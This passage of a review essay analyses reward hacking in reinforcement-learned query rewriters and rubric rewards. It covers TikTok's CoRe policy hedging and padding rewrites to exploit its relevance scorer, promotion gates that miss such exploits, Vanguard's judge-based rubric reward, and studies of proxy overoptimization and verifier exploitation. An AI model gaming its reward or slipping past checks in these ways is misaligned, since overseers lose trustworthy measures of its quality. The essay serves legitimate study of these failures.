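The first was hedging, in which the policy learned to add clauses naming several things the user might want. After the bicycle video, it might rewrite "chain" as "fix bicycle chain, clean bike chain, replace chain, chain tools". The relevance model slightly favors shared words, much as dense retrievers favor literal matches. According to Wen and colleagues, the videos people click in a session usually cover more intents than the ones they ignore, so the extra words raised $S_{\mathrm{pos}}$ and hardly affected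 $S_{\mathrm{neg}}$. In the example above, raising $S_{\mathrm{pos}}$ from 0.40 to 0.44 would increase the reward from 1.38 to 1.55.

The second cause was that the relevance model scored only the first 30 tokens, as the live system does, so a rewrite that would have run to 60 tokens got the same reward as one that ended at 30. This cap also made the problem harder to see in the average length, which can't go above 30. The cap-hit rate is a better warning sign because it can still rise after the average has flattened out.

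Writing longer answers is a familiar way to exploit a learned reward. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard GRPO training doubled the average length of a chat model's answers on one benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A modified reward produced a large gain in quality scores with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, so most of the extra text was unnecessary.

For CoRe, the evidence of reward hacking is the engineers' reading of the rewrites. The paper reports no figures from the pilot and no test of whether the hedged rewrites gave people worse results. Naming several intents could help when a query is ambiguous. But the policy was supposed to use the last video to work out which intent was likely, and it avoided that task by listing them all.

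### What the length penalty changed

The engineers multiplied the reward by two penalties:

$$r(q')=r_{\mathrm{base}}(q')\cdot\min\!\left(\frac{25}{L},\,1\right)^{0.05}\cdot 0.98^{\,c}$$

where $L$ is the length in tokens and $c$ is 1 if the cap cut the rewrite off and 0 otherwise. To test the change, they trained two candidates on the same week of data, one with the penalties and one without, and compared them on the following week:

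| | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward $r$ | 1.334 | 1.352 |
| $S_{\mathrm{pos}}$ | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| $S_{\mathrm{pos}}/S_{\mathrm{rand}}$ | 11.38 | 11.83 |
| Average length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Cap-hit rate | 0.82 | 0.38 |

The rewrites became 17% shorter, and the cap-hit rate fell by more than half. The main reward also rose, but this metric includes the penalties, so a model that hits the cap less often scores higher even if its rewrites are no better. A rewrite that hits the cap keeps $(25/30)^{0.05}\times 0.98 = 0.971$ of its reward. If the other rewrites lose nothing, which is likely given their average lengths, the average factor is 0.976 without the penalties in training and 0.989 with them. Dividing each reward by its factor gives about 1.37 for both candidates.

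The comparison therefore shows that much shorter rewrites received about the same underlying reward, but it doesn't confirm the explanation of the exploit. If hedging raised $S_{\mathrm{pos}}$, the candidate that was free to hedge should have had the higher $S_{\mathrm{pos}}$, but its score was 5% lower. The difference could be chance, since there was only one run of each kind, or hedging may have stopped raising $S_{\mathrm{pos}}$ once most rewrites reached the cap.

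The penalties are also mild. Hitting the cap lowers the reward by 2.9%, which a 2.6% rise in $S_{\mathrm{pos}}$ offsets. A policy that fits its hedges into 25 tokens incurs no penalty. If all 30 rewrites for a query hit the cap, the penalty can't change which ones win, just as SAGE's penalty has no effect when every query is a copy. The penalties affect the pairs least when the whole policy drifts toward long rewrites, which is when Wen and colleagues expect the penalties to add up.

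The online retailer JD.com uses a much stronger length term for its query rewriter. *Relevance Matters* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the reward by the original query's length divided by the rewrite's, partly to discourage "simple term appending". Doubling a rewrite's length halves that factor. This may also penalize useful additions, such as expanding "NB" to "New Balance", though a separate bonus for different wording offsets some of the penalty.

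Neither company's penalty removes the scorer's bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias in a reward redirects optimization toward others. CoRe's policy could still learn to pack more keywords into fewer tokens, which no length metric would detect.

### The promotion gate

Each weekly candidate has to pass an automatic gate before it replaces the deployed model. All three reward metrics in the table above must improve, and four stability metrics must stay within set bounds:

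- average length, to detect verbosity
- cap-hit rate, to detect the rambling that the cap hides
- entropy over the ten likeliest next tokens, to detect a policy that is becoming too narrow
- surprisal, which measures how unlikely the model finds its own rewrites, to detect a breakdown in training

Over the five months, the gate promoted 16 of 20 candidates. It held back three because of stability metrics and one because the main reward fell. Wen and colleagues point out that a gate based on rewards alone would have promoted the first three. But they don't report which metrics failed or whether the candidates would have given users worse results, so some of the three may have been harmless.

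Experiments at JD.com show why it helps to track several measures. Dai and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on the relevance reward alone. Its relevance score rose from 72.3% to 84.2%, so a gate that checked only relevance would have promoted it, but its rewrites' recall of products that people had clicked fell from 63.7% to 34.1%.

Testing on the following week's logs guards against a policy that has memorized particular searches. It does little against an exploit, because the same relevance model assigns the scores, and if it overrates a hedge one week, it will probably do so the next. A second scorer could help if it doesn't share the error. The stability metrics revealed the exploit because they don't depend on the relevance model, but each detects only the type of failure it was designed to measure. A policy that drifted toward popular topics, or invented details in short and fluent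 rewrites, could pass all seven tests.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends fixing a gate's thresholds before the run and requiring an improvement larger than the normal variation between runs. CoRe's gate is automatic, but it accepts an improvement of any size. If a candidate were only as good as the deployed model, each reward metric would still rise by chance about half the time. All three would rise in one week out of eight if they were independent, and in one out of two if they always moved together. Some of the 16 promotions may therefore have made no real difference.

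Small errors could also build up, because each run starts from the last promoted model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied this over four rounds of training, with a large reward model standing in for human labelers. Policies that continued from the previous round failed to recover once they had overoptimized. Starting each round from the original model was the most robust choice, but it left less room for further gains.

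CoRe's weekly updates may be gentler than those rounds, and its stability bounds should eventually catch a slow drift in length. But CoRe is in a worse position to correct its scorer's errors. Wolf and colleagues retrained the reward model in every round on fresh preferences about the policy's latest outputs, which gradually corrected its errors. CoRe's new search logs show which videos people clicked, but they don't correct the relevance model's scores for hedged rewrites.

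### The relevance model changes in March

In early March, TikTok upgraded the live relevance model, which also changed the training scorer. That week's candidate had trained on the old model's scores, but the gate tested it with the new model. Its lead over the deployed rewriter in the main reward jumped to about 0.07, while its ratio of clicked to random scores was about 0.6 lower than the deployed rewriter's. The differences returned to their usual range once later candidates had trained on the new scores.

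The gate still gave a usable comparison because it scored both models with the same version of the scorer. If the new version gives every rewrite higher scores, the candidate gains no advantage. The fall in the ratio may also mean little, because random videos score only about 0.03 on average, and a change of 0.002 in that average would move the ratio by 0.6.

Still, the episode doesn't fit the published rule, which requires all three reward metrics to improve. A candidate whose ratio fell should have been rejected, but none of the four rejected candidates matches this one. Three had flat reward metrics, and the fourth had a lower main reward. Either the engineers made an exception or the gate is less strict in practice than the published rule.

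The upgrade also happened to test both models with a scorer that neither had trained on. The candidate kept its lead, which suggests that its latest gains weren't specific to the old scorer. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one week and the new scorer probably shares many of the old one's biases.

A paired comparison also can't show whether the new scorer is easier to exploit than the old one. Every later candidate trains on the new scorer's errors, and a penalty designed for the old scorer's word-overlap bias may not suit the new one. Developers who use a live model as the scorer should probably treat each upgrade as a new reward and read a sample of rewrites from before and after the change.

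### What tests with users add

The best evidence that CoRe helps people comes from A/B tests, which randomly assign users to search with or without a change. TikTok ran two, each with 10% to 30% of users per group. The first added the rewrites to the final ranking stage. The second also used them to find candidate videos and rank them initially. Wen and colleagues report more clicks, more long clicks and fewer repeat searches with different words. They also report that people preferred the new results in side-by-side comparisons.

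They publish no effect sizes for these results. They call the improvements in the first test and the reductions in changed queries in both tests statistically significant, but with so many users even a tiny effect can be significant. The side-by-side comparison is the most direct human judgment in the paper, but they don't report the number of judges, the number of queries or the share who preferred CoRe. The average relevance factor, another headline metric, depends on the relevance model's scores, so it isn't independent of the training reward.

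Other companies do publish such numbers:

| System | Published effects in A/B tests |
|---|---|
| CoRe, TikTok | Direction only |
| WeWrite, WeChat | Views over 10 seconds +1.07%, reformulated queries −2.97% |
| HyFormer, Douyin | Changed queries −0.236%, videos watched to the end +1.111% |
| JD.com's rewriter | Purchases per user +0.181%, click-through +0.082% |

*HyFormer* (2026) describes a ranking model for Douyin, TikTok's sister app in China, so it shows only what size of change a similar search service reports as substantial. The closest comparison is WeWrite, from *When & How to Write for Personalized Demand-aware Query Rewriting* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which also uses a person's recent videos to rewrite queries for video search, but with a different reward. Cheng, Wang and colleagues find cases where someone gave up on a search, typed a new query and then watched a result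 for more than ten seconds. They reward the policy for writing something close to that second query, with a bonus for queries that many people have typed. A list of possible intents would usually score badly on both, so the exploit found in CoRe should be much harder in WeWrite.

A drop in changed queries is usually a good sign, because poor results make people search again. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that made Bing's results so poor that queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user, through extra ad clicks, by more than 30%. But fewer queries can also mean that people are giving up, so the paper recommends reducing them only as long as people still complete their tasks. CoRe's increase in long clicks makes it less likely that people were giving up.

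*Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a more direct measure. Trained judges review whole search sessions, including video recordings, and label whether each one succeeded. Models trained on those labels score sessions in live experiments. The measure agreed with the number of sessions per user in seven of 12 validation experiments, disagreed in one and was inconclusive in four. It is still an automated scorer and could have its own errors, but CoRe's policy would not have trained on it.

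CoRe's A/B tests also don't isolate the exploit's effect, because they compare whole stages of the launch rather than long rewrites with short ones. Wen and colleagues report no user test for any of the 16 weekly promotions. Engagement metrics can also be misleading. In another of their experiments, the rewrite's score replaced the original relevance signal in the final ranking. Some engagement metrics were higher than when the system used both, but unsafe content and irrelevant results for rarer queries became more common.

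Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, tested its training scorer more directly. *LEAPS* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) compared the scorer with trained annotators on 5,000 query-product pairs and found about 95% agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, which corrects for chance agreement). It then repeated the reinforcement learning on 1,000 queries with human relevance labels as the reward. On F1@20, which combines precision and recall in the top 20 results, the policy trained on human labels scored 0.82 and the one trained on the scorer scored 0.81. Human experts had judged those results independently of the scorer, so the similar scores are good evidence that the policy had not learned to exploit it much. A similar rerun at TikTok would show whether human labels also lead the policy to hedge.

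Even a test with users can favor the wrong model if the users like the flaw. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update passed its checks even though it made ChatGPT flatter people and endorse their doubts and anger. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the result. No launch metric tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. The company has since committed to blocking launches based on such impressions, even when the A/B tests look good.

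## Vanguard's rewriter: expert judgments and outside judges

The investment company Vanguard tried to build expert judgment into the reward before training started. In October 2026, Bansal and colleagues described how experts there graded about 100 rewrites and gave reasons. The researchers turned those reasons into a rubric. A language model scored every new rewrite against it, and that score became part of the reward. Two other models, not used in training, then rated the answers that the search results led to. The trained policy found more answers, but the checks on the reward are weaker than the paper suggests.

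### From 100 graded rewrites to a reward

The method has four steps:

1. Experts look at a question, a rewrite, the accepted answers and the passages that the rewrite retrieved. They grade from 0 to 2 whether those passages answer the question, and explain the grade by scoring the rewrite on four qualities.
2. The researchers write the four qualities into a prompt for a judge model, with a short description of what earns 0, 1 or 2.
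3. They compare the judge's scores with the experts' grades.
4. They train the policy with GRPO on a blend of the judge's score and a retrieval reward.

The judge gives each quality a score $s_c$ of 0, 1 or 2, and the rubric reward is a weighted sum:

$$R_{\mathrm{rubric}}=0.35\,\frac{s_{\mathrm{intent}}}{2}+0.25\,\frac{s_{\mathrm{entities}}}{2}+0.25\,\frac{s_{\mathrm{specificity}}}{2}+0.15\,\frac{s_{\mathrm{form}}}{2}$$

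The first two terms measure whether the rewrite keeps the user's meaning and the important names, dates and terms. The third measures whether it adds words that narrow the search, and the fourth whether it is a clean, single-line query. Weighted rubrics of this kind come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which treats an ordinary right-or-wrong check as a rubric with a single criterion.

The full reward is

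$$R=a\,g\,\gamma_{\mathrm{faith}}\,\gamma_{\mathrm{form}}+(1-a)\,R_{\mathrm{rubric}},\qquad g=\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{\sum_{r\in H}1/\log_2(r+1)}{1+0.63+0.5}\right)$$

where $H$ is the set of ranks in the top $k$ at which a passage contains an accepted answer. The denominator is what three such passages at ranks 1 to 3 would earn. The two $\gamma$ factors lower the retrieval reward for rewrites that drop the question's words or have formatting faults. With $I$ for the share of the question's content words that the rewrite keeps and $E$ for the share of its names, numbers and dates,

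$$\gamma_{\mathrm{faith}}=0.4+0.6\,\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{I+E}{1.6}\right)$$

Suppose the question is "Can children take ibuprofen?" and the rewrite is "paediatric ibuprofen dosing". The rewrite keeps one of the question's three content words and its one important term, so $\gamma_{\mathrm{faith}}$ is 0.90. If passages with the answer appear at ranks 2 and 7, $g$ is 0.45 and the retrieval part of the reward is 0.41. A judge might give the rewrite 1 for intent, because it drifts a little toward dosing, and 2 for everything else, for an overall judge score of 0.825. With $a = 0.7$, the reward is 0.53.

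As the formula is written, $g$ has a flaw when $k$ is 10, because it favors finding many passages that contain the answer over ranking one of them first. A single answer passage at rank 1 scores 0.47, but seven at ranks 4 to 10 score the full 1.0, even though none of the top three results contains the answer.

### Google queries instead of financial documents

Bansal and colleagues argue that judging a rewrite in finance takes knowledge of regulations and of a company's own vocabulary. But they ran their experiments on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, where anyone with the accepted answer and the passages can judge a search. The results therefore don't show whether a rubric can pass on financial experts' judgment.

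It isn't clear that the rubric used in the experiments came from the experts. A note under the published prompt describes its criteria as a "domain-general distillation used for the pilot", to be replaced by the experts' rubric in a specialist field. Computing $g$ also requires an accepted answer for each question, although the paper describes the method as not needing one. To use this reward on its own documents, Vanguard would have to write answers to thousands of questions or find another retrieval term.

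The policy is Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model that writes eight rewrites per question. The training set has 79,000 questions and the evaluation set has 9,000. These sizes match the training and validation sets of the standard split, which *Beyond Correctness* (2025) lists as 79,168 and 8,757 questions, plus a separate test set of 3,610. Developers normally use a validation set to choose settings, so results on the test set would have been more reliable.

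### Results with and without the rubric

Recall here means the percentage of questions with an answer passage in the top 3 or top 10. The last column gives the percentage of questions whose eight rewrites did not all earn the same reward before training. GRPO learns only from these questions.

| Query | Recall@3 | MRR@3 | Recall@10 | MRR@10 | Groups with unequal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
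| Raw question | 71.91 | 0.6296 | 83.32 | 0.6505 | – |
| Rewrite by a prompted model | 67.90 | 0.5876 | 80.60 | 0.6107 | – |
| Hit-or-miss reward | 67.96 | 0.5885 | 80.82 | 0.6122 | 6.5% |
| DeepRetrieval's reward | 68.54 | 0.5929 | 80.95 | 0.6157 | 17.5% |
| Retrieval-only reward | 71.94 | 0.6296 | 81.96 | 0.6275 | 41.4% |
| With rubric, $a=0.85$ | 74.00 | 0.6551 | 83.94 | 0.6690 | 44.6% |
| With rubric, $a=0.70$ | 73.62 | 0.6499 | 83.91 | 0.6686 | 43.9% |
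| With rubric, $a=0.55$ | 73.92 | 0.6555 | 83.93 | 0.6696 | 44.1% |

In the last four rows, the two depths come from separate policies, one trained with $k = 3$ and one with $k = 10$.

The paper's headline gain of "up to 6%" in Recall@3 is the difference between 74.00 and 67.96, in percentage points. But 67.96 is the score of the hit-or-miss policy, which does worse than sending the user's question unchanged. A company deciding whether to use a rewriter would compare it with the unchanged question. The gain over that baseline is 2.09 points, roughly three times the sampling error on about 9,000 questions. All three rubric weights give similar results, which also makes a lucky run less likely. At $k = 10$ the gain is 0.62 points, about the size of the sampling error.

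The rewriter trained on the retrieval-only reward matched the raw question at $k = 3$ and did worse at $k = 10$, where recall fell to 81.96 and MRR to 0.6275. The flaw in $g$ may partly explain this, since a policy can earn more of this reward by retrieving more answer passages for easy questions without finding any for hard ones.

Bansal and colleagues attribute the failure of the hit-or-miss reward to hard questions, where all eight rewrites miss and earn the same reward of zero. They found this in 18.34% of groups. If 6.5% of groups had mixed results, all eight rewrites must have succeeded in the remaining 75%. Most of the lost training signal therefore came from easy questions, where a finer reward can only improve the order of results that already include an answer.

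The comparison also has a confound. The paper says that only the reward differs between runs, but according to its list of settings, the runs with dense rewards replaced groups whose rewards were all equal, while the hit-or-miss run kept them. With eight questions per step, the hit-or-miss policy averaged about one useful question every two steps. The other policies could have had up to eight per step, so some of their advantage may come from this replacement.

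### The rerun of DeepRetrieval's reward

The score of 68.54 is weak evidence of how well DeepRetrieval itself works, because the Vanguard study used the reward that Jiang and colleagues designed for medical literature searches, not the one they designed for Natural Questions. The study also changed the model, the training algorithm and the retriever, and made the KL penalty 100 times stronger.

The retriever probably matters most. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, BM25 put an answer in the top five for 43.8% of the raw questions, and the trained policy raised that to 57.5%. Vanguard's retriever, which the paper never names, puts an answer in the top three for 71.91% of raw questions. If it is a dense retriever trained on these questions, rewording them could easily make retrieval worse, as it did with BGE.

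### Two results that look wrong

Bansal and colleagues also tested each policy at the depth it had not trained for. On the top three results, the retrieval-only $k = 10$ policy scored 2.96 points below its $k = 3$ counterpart, while the rubric-trained $k = 10$ policies scored at most 0.42 points below theirs. They conclude that a pure retrieval reward overfits to one cutoff and that the rubric prevents this.

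However, the retrieval-only numbers can't all be right. The policy trained at $k = 3$ has an MRR@3 of 0.6296 but an MRR@10 of 0.6146. Including lower-ranked results can't reduce MRR, so MRR@10 can't be lower than MRR@3 on the same questions.

The policy trained at $k = 10$ has a less obvious problem. Its recall rises by 12.98 points and its MRR by 0.0320 between the top three and the top ten. Dividing the MRR gain by the recall gain (0.1298 as a fraction) gives an average reciprocal rank of 0.247 for the additional answers, so nearly all of them would have to be at rank 4, where the reciprocal rank is 0.25. The same calculation for the raw question gives 0.183, which fits a more natural spread over ranks 4 to 10.

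If the error is in the $k = 3$ policy's figures (71.94 and 0.6296), the evidence for overfitting to a cutoff may disappear. The rubric's gain over the raw question would still hold, but its gain over the retrieval-only reward is uncertain until the researchers correct the numbers.

### What the rubric may have taught the policy

The rubric could improve search by keeping the policy from writing bad queries. Rewriting with a prompted model lowers Recall@3 by 4 points, and three of the rubric's four criteria mainly penalize damage to the question.

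The rubric might also encourage the policy to write remembered answers into its queries, as DeepRetrieval's policy did on the same dataset. The judge's prompt rewards a rewrite for making explicit the entities "the answer depends on" and for adding terms that "target answer-bearing evidence". If a question asks who did something, adding the right person's name could satisfy both criteria and also raise the retrieval reward. Bansal and colleagues didn't check for this.

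Recall can't show whether the policy learned to exploit the retriever, because recall and the retrieval part of the reward, which has 55% to 85% of the weight, use the same retriever and look for the same accepted answers in the passages. The study never swaps the retriever, so a policy that had learned the retriever's quirks would score just as well. The paper presents recall as a held-out measure that would expose a policy gaming the rubric. Recall is independent of the judge, so a policy that raised only the judge's scores would gain nothing on it.

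### Was the rubric checked on held-out labels?

The paper says the researchers validated the rubric against held-out expert judgments before training. It says the rubric has to separate good rewrites from weak ones and put them in the experts' order, but it gives no figure for the agreement between the judge and the experts.

Other studies report this number from samples of about the same size. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional questions in finance and law, compared judge models with experts on 101 tasks. The model it chose as judge reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.603 with the experts, while two experts reached 0.589 with each other. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.76 between its training judge and human annotators, who were two of the paper's authors.

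Vanguard drew the rubric from the experts' reasons for grading the 100 pairs, then validated it against their grades on the same pairs, so the labels weren't held out in the usual sense. According to the paper, the pairs also supplied examples for the judge's prompt, but the published prompt contains none. A rubric tends to fit the examples it came from, so writing it from half of the pairs and testing it on the other half would have been a fairer check.

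The labels and the scores also measure different things, because the experts graded whether the retrieved passages answered the question, while the judge gets only the question and the rewrite. A word-for-word copy of the question keeps its meaning and names and is a clean query, so the rubric should give it at least 0.75 whether or not the search succeeds. Yet the validation treats copies as weak rewrites that should score low, even though the raw question beats the prompted model's rewrites by 4 points on this dataset.

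Even a good result on these 100 pairs would apply only to the kind of rewrites the experts saw, and the trained policy's rewrites may look different. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* handled this better. It sampled from ten points between steps 20 and 200 of training, so the annotators graded outputs the policy produced while it was being trained against the judge. Bansal and colleagues suggest that experts regrade periodically to detect such drift, but they don't report any regrading.

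### The two outside judges

To test whether the policy had merely learned to please its own judge, the study looked at final answers. A fixed language model answered each question using only the retrieved passages. Two judges then saw the question, the accepted answer and the model's answer, and rated the answer from 1 to 10 without the rubric. Dividing by 10 gives these averages:

| Reward | First judge | Mistral-7B | Average |
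|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-only, $k=3$ | 0.6369 | 0.8496 | 0.7432 |
| With rubric ($a=0.70$), $k=3$ | 0.6469 | 0.8639 | 0.7554 |
| Retrieval-only, $k=10$ | 0.6444 | 0.8603 | 0.7528 |
| With rubric ($a=0.85$), $k=10$ | 0.6531 | 0.8683 | 0.7616 |

Both judges rated the rubric-trained policies above the retrieval-only ones at both depths and all three weights. The gains are about a tenth of a point on the ten-point scale, roughly what two more correct answers per hundred questions would produce. These ratings are better evidence than recall, because a passage that contains the answer's text only by coincidence won't usually help a model answer the question. The paper counts three independent measures in favor of the rubric, but the third is the average of the other two.

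Judging without the rubric is a sound way to look for exploitation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that a judge shown no rubric preferred the untrained model to policies trained on rubric scores. The Vanguard study, however, has no answer scores for the raw question or the untrained rewriter, so its judges can't show whether training made answers better than no rewriting at all.

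The first outside judge is also unidentified. The study calls it OpenCompass, but *OpenCompass* (2026) describes an evaluation platform that sends answers to whichever judge model the user selects. Bansal and colleagues don't name the training judge either. They say that the two outside judges come from different model families and that Mistral-7B, the second, comes from a different family than the training judge. Readers can't tell from the paper whether the first outside judge shares a family, or even a model, with the training judge.

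Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, seems a lenient judge. In the first row of the table, 71.94% of questions had an answer passage in the top three. Even if all of those earned full marks, the other questions would have to average 0.46 to produce the mean of 0.8496. The answering model may have answered some from memory or read more than three passages (one caption says five), but the judge may also score wrong answers too generously.

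### Does a disagreement of 0.12 show independence?

The paper reports that the two judges disagree on about 12% of items and concludes that they score independently. But the number isn't a percentage of items. It is the average, over all questions, of the standard deviation of the two scores. For two scores $x$ and $y$, that is half the distance between them:

$$\mathrm{SD}(x,y)=\frac{|x-y|}{2}$$

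In the first row, the judges' averages differ by $0.8496-0.6369=0.2127$. The average distance between their scores can't be smaller than that, so the average standard deviation must be at least 0.106. The reported value is 0.1199, and nearly all of it comes from one judge giving higher marks than the other. If Mistral-7B's scores were just the first judge's plus about two points out of ten, the disagreement would still be about 0.11, but the second judge would add no information.

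The small remainder suggests that the judges seldom reverse their usual order. Given an average distance of 0.2398 and an average difference of 0.2127, the first judge can have scored higher on at most 14% of questions. The figure's stability across the eight runs isn't evidence of independence either, because a constant difference in leniency would be just as stable.

What matters is whether the judges make the same mistakes, and measuring that requires correct labels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared nine models from seven families with the majority label of 100 people per item, on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each pair of judges, Kohli computed the correlation between their errors. With $k$ judges and an average correlation $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth

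$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391 on the main dataset, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. Two judges with that correlation would be worth 1.44. Vanguard's judges had the accepted answer in front of them, which should prevent many shared mistakes, so their correlation could be lower. The study has no human ratings of the answers from which to calculate it.

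Agreement between judges also doesn't show that they agree with people. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the rubric clauses on which five judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, the judges' agreement with each other rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with expert ratings didn't measurably change. Vanguard paid experts to grade 100 rewrites before training. Having them grade the trained policy's results too would have tested both the reward and the two outside judges.

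## Testing for exploitation with a second scorer

A developer can look for exploitation by rating the policy's outputs with a second scorer that was not used in training. If the training score keeps rising while the second score stalls or falls, the policy has probably learned something that only the training scorer rewards. Vanguard's two outside judges were one version of this check. The check works only to the extent that the two scorers make different mistakes, and their mistakes often overlap.

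### Gold and proxy reward models

The best-known experiments of this kind are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to compare outputs throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against one of the smaller models, the proxy, and tracked the gold model's score, which the optimization never used.

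They optimized in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In both cases they measured how far the result had moved from the initial policy by the square root of the KL divergence:

$$d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so $d$ is 1.35 for 16 samples and 2.43 for 1,000. The gold score rose at first and then fell, and these formulas fitted it well:

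$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}-\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly it fades. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. It returns to its starting value at twice the peak distance for best-of-$n$ and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning, and further optimization leaves the policy worse than the initial one. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

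Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, while the proxy score was higher with it. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

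Errors like those in the earlier best-of-16 example can't explain the fall in the gold score. In that example, quality and error were independent and normally distributed, so more selection always brought more quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which the policy produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

The setup makes a second scorer look more reliable than it usually is. The gold model supplied the labels, so its score is true quality by definition. A developer who checks one retriever with another can't assume the second one measures true quality, and the paper warns that real reward models may have correlated errors.

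### When the error has a heavy tail

Developers often rely on the KL penalty to limit the damage from a flawed score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty can fail completely if the score is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the chance that an output scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$, for $t$ of at least 1, and that the extreme scores are all errors. One output in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 1.5 with a KL divergence of only 0.013. If the score were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the same gain would need a divergence of at least 1.5. Both the KL penalty and any change in quality are tiny because the other 999 outputs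 in a thousand are no better than before.

Kwa and colleagues show that for any heavy-tailed score, some policy achieves an average as high as you like with a divergence as small as you like, though training may not find it. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty on divergence raises quality without limit.

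The independence condition matters. Suppose a scorer's errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but are large on middling outputs and absent on very good or very bad ones. The highest scores will then go to middling outputs, and quality will stop improving however high the score gets.

The researchers tested two reward models, and both seemed to be light-tailed. They also searched for token strings that would get extreme scores from one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. It was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add only about 0.02 to the average score at a divergence of 13.35. The researchers suspect that the decline in the 2022 experiments came from errors that depend on quality.

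Most retrieval rewards have an upper limit, which prevents this failure. Cosine similarity and NDCG can't exceed 1. BM25 scores grow with the length of the query, but a cap on length also caps the score. The ratio in CoRe's reward could become enormous if the ignored videos scored close to zero, so its upper limit of 20 is useful. A limit doesn't prevent milder exploits, though, such as the hedging that CoRe's policy learned.

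### Weak and strong verifiers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) followed exploitation through training in more detail in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the data company Scale AI. They trained a policy to answer medical and science questions, each with a list of weighted criteria, such as a fact that the answer should mention. A language model, the verifier, decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

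They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO four times, once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in each of two fields. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 formed a reference panel used only for evaluation. The panel used the same criteria as the verifiers, so any difference in score came from how the verifiers and the panel applied them.

Every 25 steps, the researchers computed an exploitation rate on 300 test questions:

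$$\mathrm{ExploitationRate}(t)=\frac{\sum_{i,k}w_{i,k}\,N^{(t)}_{i,k}\,J^{(t)}_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k}w_{i,k}\,N^{(t)}_{i,k}}$$

$w_{i,k}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ of question $i$. $N$ is 1 if the training verifier credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel models reject it. If the verifier newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

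| Training verifier | Field | Agreement with panel before training | Agreement with human experts (macro-F1) | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medical | 82.9% | 76.3 | 39% → 65% |
| Weak | Science | 75.8% | 74.5 | 63% → 75% |
| Strong | Medical | 92.1% | 80.2 | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 92.1% | 80.1 | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising until the end of training or close to it, while the panel's score levelled off. In the medical run, the panel's score peaked at step 250. The researchers also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The weak-verifier policy peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The strong-verifier policy ended at 0.316, close to its best. HealthBench used its own criteria and a different grading model,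 GPT-4.1, so the weak-verifier policy's decline is good evidence that it really got worse. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in the exploitation rate, about 25 points.

The rise in the rate is better evidence of exploitation than its level. The 39% rate in the first 25 steps mostly shows that the weak verifier makes many mistakes, since the policy had little time to learn to exploit them. But the rate is the share of new credits that are wrong, so it can also rise because correct ones become rarer, without any increase in wrong ones. Whatever the cause of the rise, a higher training reward becomes weaker evidence of quality.

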